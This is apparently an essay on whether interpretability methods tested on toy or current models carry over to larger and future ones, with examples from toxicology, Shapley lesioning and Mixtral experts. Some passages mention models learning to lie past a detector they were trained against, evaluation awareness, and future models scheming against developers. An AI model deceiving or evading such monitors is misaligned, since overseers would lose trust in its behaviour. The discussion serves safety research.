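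Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but this is only a correlation, and a trial that fed people aflatoxins would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the poisons. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Researchers also found the same kind of DNA mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, without following the whole process in a living person.

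The same reasoning can work for interpretability. The method of Minder and colleagues relies on the trace that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. Anyone can check an ordinary chatbot for such a trace without knowing its faults. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, which is a good reason to expect the method to do worse on faults that come from broad training.

This comparison is harder to make for models that don't exist yet. Researchers could compare rat cells with human cells, but no one can examine the activations of a model nobody has trained. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi raises a related doubt, arguing that comparative process tracing is unlikely to help much with typical attempts to predict effects in economics and public policy. In AI, the best substitute may be to compare successive generations of models and see whether the stages a method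 depends on are changing.

Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it was meant to improve. In Trott's summary, an irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest faster, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, whose wages fell. Similarly, if a company trains a model until a lie detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Tests on models that had never been trained against the detector would not reveal this.

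### Connecting the toy to the real model

Researchers can also test whether a result carries over by building a series of models between the toy and the real one. Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), points out that the network and the data can be simplified separately. Researchers can train a large network on simple data, for example, or a small one on complex data. If a result holds in the toy but not in the real model, it must stop holding somewhere in the series. Liu recommends changing one feature at a time to find out where.

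One of Liu's students was studying a puzzling behaviour in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained on a standard set of small photographs. The student reproduced the behaviour in a very simple network trained on points in a plane. But it was unclear whether the cause was the same, and a measurement that worked on the toy didn't work on the real model. Liu suggested keeping the complex network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. Researchers can use a halfway case like this to tell whether the network or the data makes the difference.

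Studies of arithmetic have already used such halfway cases. In one, a small network switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock as its attention returned to normal. In another, a copy of GPT-2-XL trained only on sums lacked the short waves found in the pre-trained model, so size alone does not produce them.

Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that appear only when two features change together. It also takes many experiments, and these can't extend beyond the most advanced model researchers can use. Still, a trend across these experiments is better evidence than a single success on a toy problem. In the random-network test of SAEs, for instance, interpretability scores distinguished trained networks from random ones less well as the models grew.

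### From 19 neurons to 56 billion parameters

A method from neuroscience has carried over, at least in part. Neuroscientists have long studied what a part of the brain does by looking at what goes wrong when it is damaged. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) tested this approach on a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

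Removing one part at a time gave confusing results. Removing one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal, yet removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no harm. The neuron stood for "no action", and the connection kept its activity low. Without the connection, a signal from another neuron made the neuron overactive and the player froze. When the researchers removed that signal too, the network played normally again.

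They got a clearer picture by removing many combinations of parts and computing a Shapley value for each part, a measure from game theory. Imagine starting with a network that has lost all its parts and restoring them one by one in a random order. If *S* is the set of parts already in place when part *i* returns, and *v* is the network's score, the Shapley value is

*φᵢ* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

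To see why this helps, suppose that only the two connections to the "no action" neuron matter and that the scores are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Connections in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 300 |
| Only the one that keeps the neuron quiet | 300 |
| Only the incoming signal | 100 |
| Neither | 300 |

The quieting connection adds nothing if it returns first and 200 points if it returns second, so its value is 100. The incoming signal lowers the score by 200 points if it returns first and makes no difference if it returns second, so its value is −100. Removing only the incoming signal from the intact network changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only single removals would have missed that the signal can lower the score. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in their network. Because the number of combinations grows very quickly, they estimated the values from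 1,000 random orders.

The method came from earlier research, so the small network served only to test it. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, later applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of the model's 32 layers contains eight sub-networks called "experts" and sends each token to only some of them. The researchers removed whole experts, so they had 256 parts to rank rather than billions.

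They ranked the experts by how much each contributed to arithmetic, then tested the ranking on school maths problems. The intact model solved about 65% of these problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-ranked expert, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

The ranking contains information about what matters in the model, but these results don't show that the method's advantage over single removals carried over. Removing just one expert cut average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, which was enough to identify it as one of the most important. To find out whether combinations are still needed at this scale, researchers would have to rank the experts using single removals and using combinations, then compare the predictions.

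### Where to run the tests

Researchers also disagree about which models and problems to start with. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems it could test on today's models. The team advises researchers to begin exploratory work in a "robustly useful setting", one that seems worth studying from several points of view and resembles future systems in important ways. It excludes toy models, very small language models and constructed model organisms, although it welcomes organisms built to have one specific property relevant to safety.

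The best argument for this policy is that a real model includes complications that nobody thought to build into a toy. For example, the team wants to know how to suppress evaluation awareness in future models, and it considers suppressing it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available ways to predict which methods will work. The case for the policy would be weaker if the methods that did best on natural problems in one generation of models did no better than other methods in the next.

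One commenter supported the focus on downstream tasks but thought artificial problems would usually be better proxies for future problems. Future systems may be very expensive to evaluate, have high situational awareness and scheme against their developers. Researchers can build such features into a model organism now. For example, prefilling may work well today only because models don't check for it. The commenter suggested making a model organism that can recognize prefilling and testing whether it still works. This could lead to the opposite conclusion from a test on an ordinary model.

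One of the strategy's writers replied that a good stand-in in a real model would be better than a model organism, because today's models already have some situational awareness and researchers can easily simulate a model that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. The writer didn't object to a model organism designed to test a particular prediction about future models, and mainly doubted that exploring one freely would lead to useful discoveries. The commenter largely agreed about exploration but still wanted more research on methods to use model organisms.

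The commenter seems to be right about prefilling. If it works on today's models whether or not it will work on wary ones, another success on an ordinary model is almost no evidence either way about wary models. A model organism that expects prefilling could give a more informative result, as long as its wariness resembles the kind that future models might develop. The case for such organisms would be much weaker if a tool's success depended more on how researchers had installed a property than on the property itself. The results on training methods already suggest this for hidden quirks.

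### Understanding first

OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should keep aiming for full understanding, because future AI will probably look very different from current models and researchers need knowledge that will still apply. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away.

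Gao also thinks this research has good ways to measure progress. One is to replace a model's activations with those that an explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so there is plenty of room to improve. Gao's team trains models in which most connections are absent. In these models, the team can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers inside an attention head). The earlier explanation of how GPT-2 Small handles sentences about Mary and John, a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, needed more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each.

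But these are new models, and explaining an existing one may be harder. Gao hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. Casper's worry that small tasks avoid the hard part applies here too. If understanding each smaller model saved no work on the next larger one, that would count against Gao's plan. An explanation of a small model would be strong evidence for the plan if it let researchers predict when a safety method would fail on a large one.

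A sceptical commenter doubts that full understanding is possible. The commenter argues that answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could make the answer wrong, and that no person can keep track of that much detail. If Gao would accept answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. Google DeepMind regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed, and thinks it should be judged on the same practical tasks as the others.

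Another critic objects to choosing research by its expected payoff. The critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and that a rule favouring results within ten years might have discouraged them. The critic thinks curiosity about how networks work is more likely to lead to a breakthrough than a carefully chosen proxy task. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true and that some researchers should work this way. But it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, and it suggests reviewing a curiosity-driven project after about two weeks.

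Induction heads, which came out of research on two-layer models, are some of the best evidence for the critic's view. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits their discovery with leading to better state space models, a family of networks that compete with transformers. Potts adds several other cases, including a 2013 method for visualising image classifiers that helped its inventors build a better classifier. But a list of successes leaves out the projects that led nowhere, so it can't show how often curiosity-driven research succeeds. A fairer comparison would follow all the projects that began in a given year, some from curiosity and some from a proxy task, and count how many produced something that people outside interpretability later used. If the curiosity-driven projects did worse even after 10 or 20 years, and their few successes were no more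 important than those of the proxy-task projects, the critic's argument would be much weaker.
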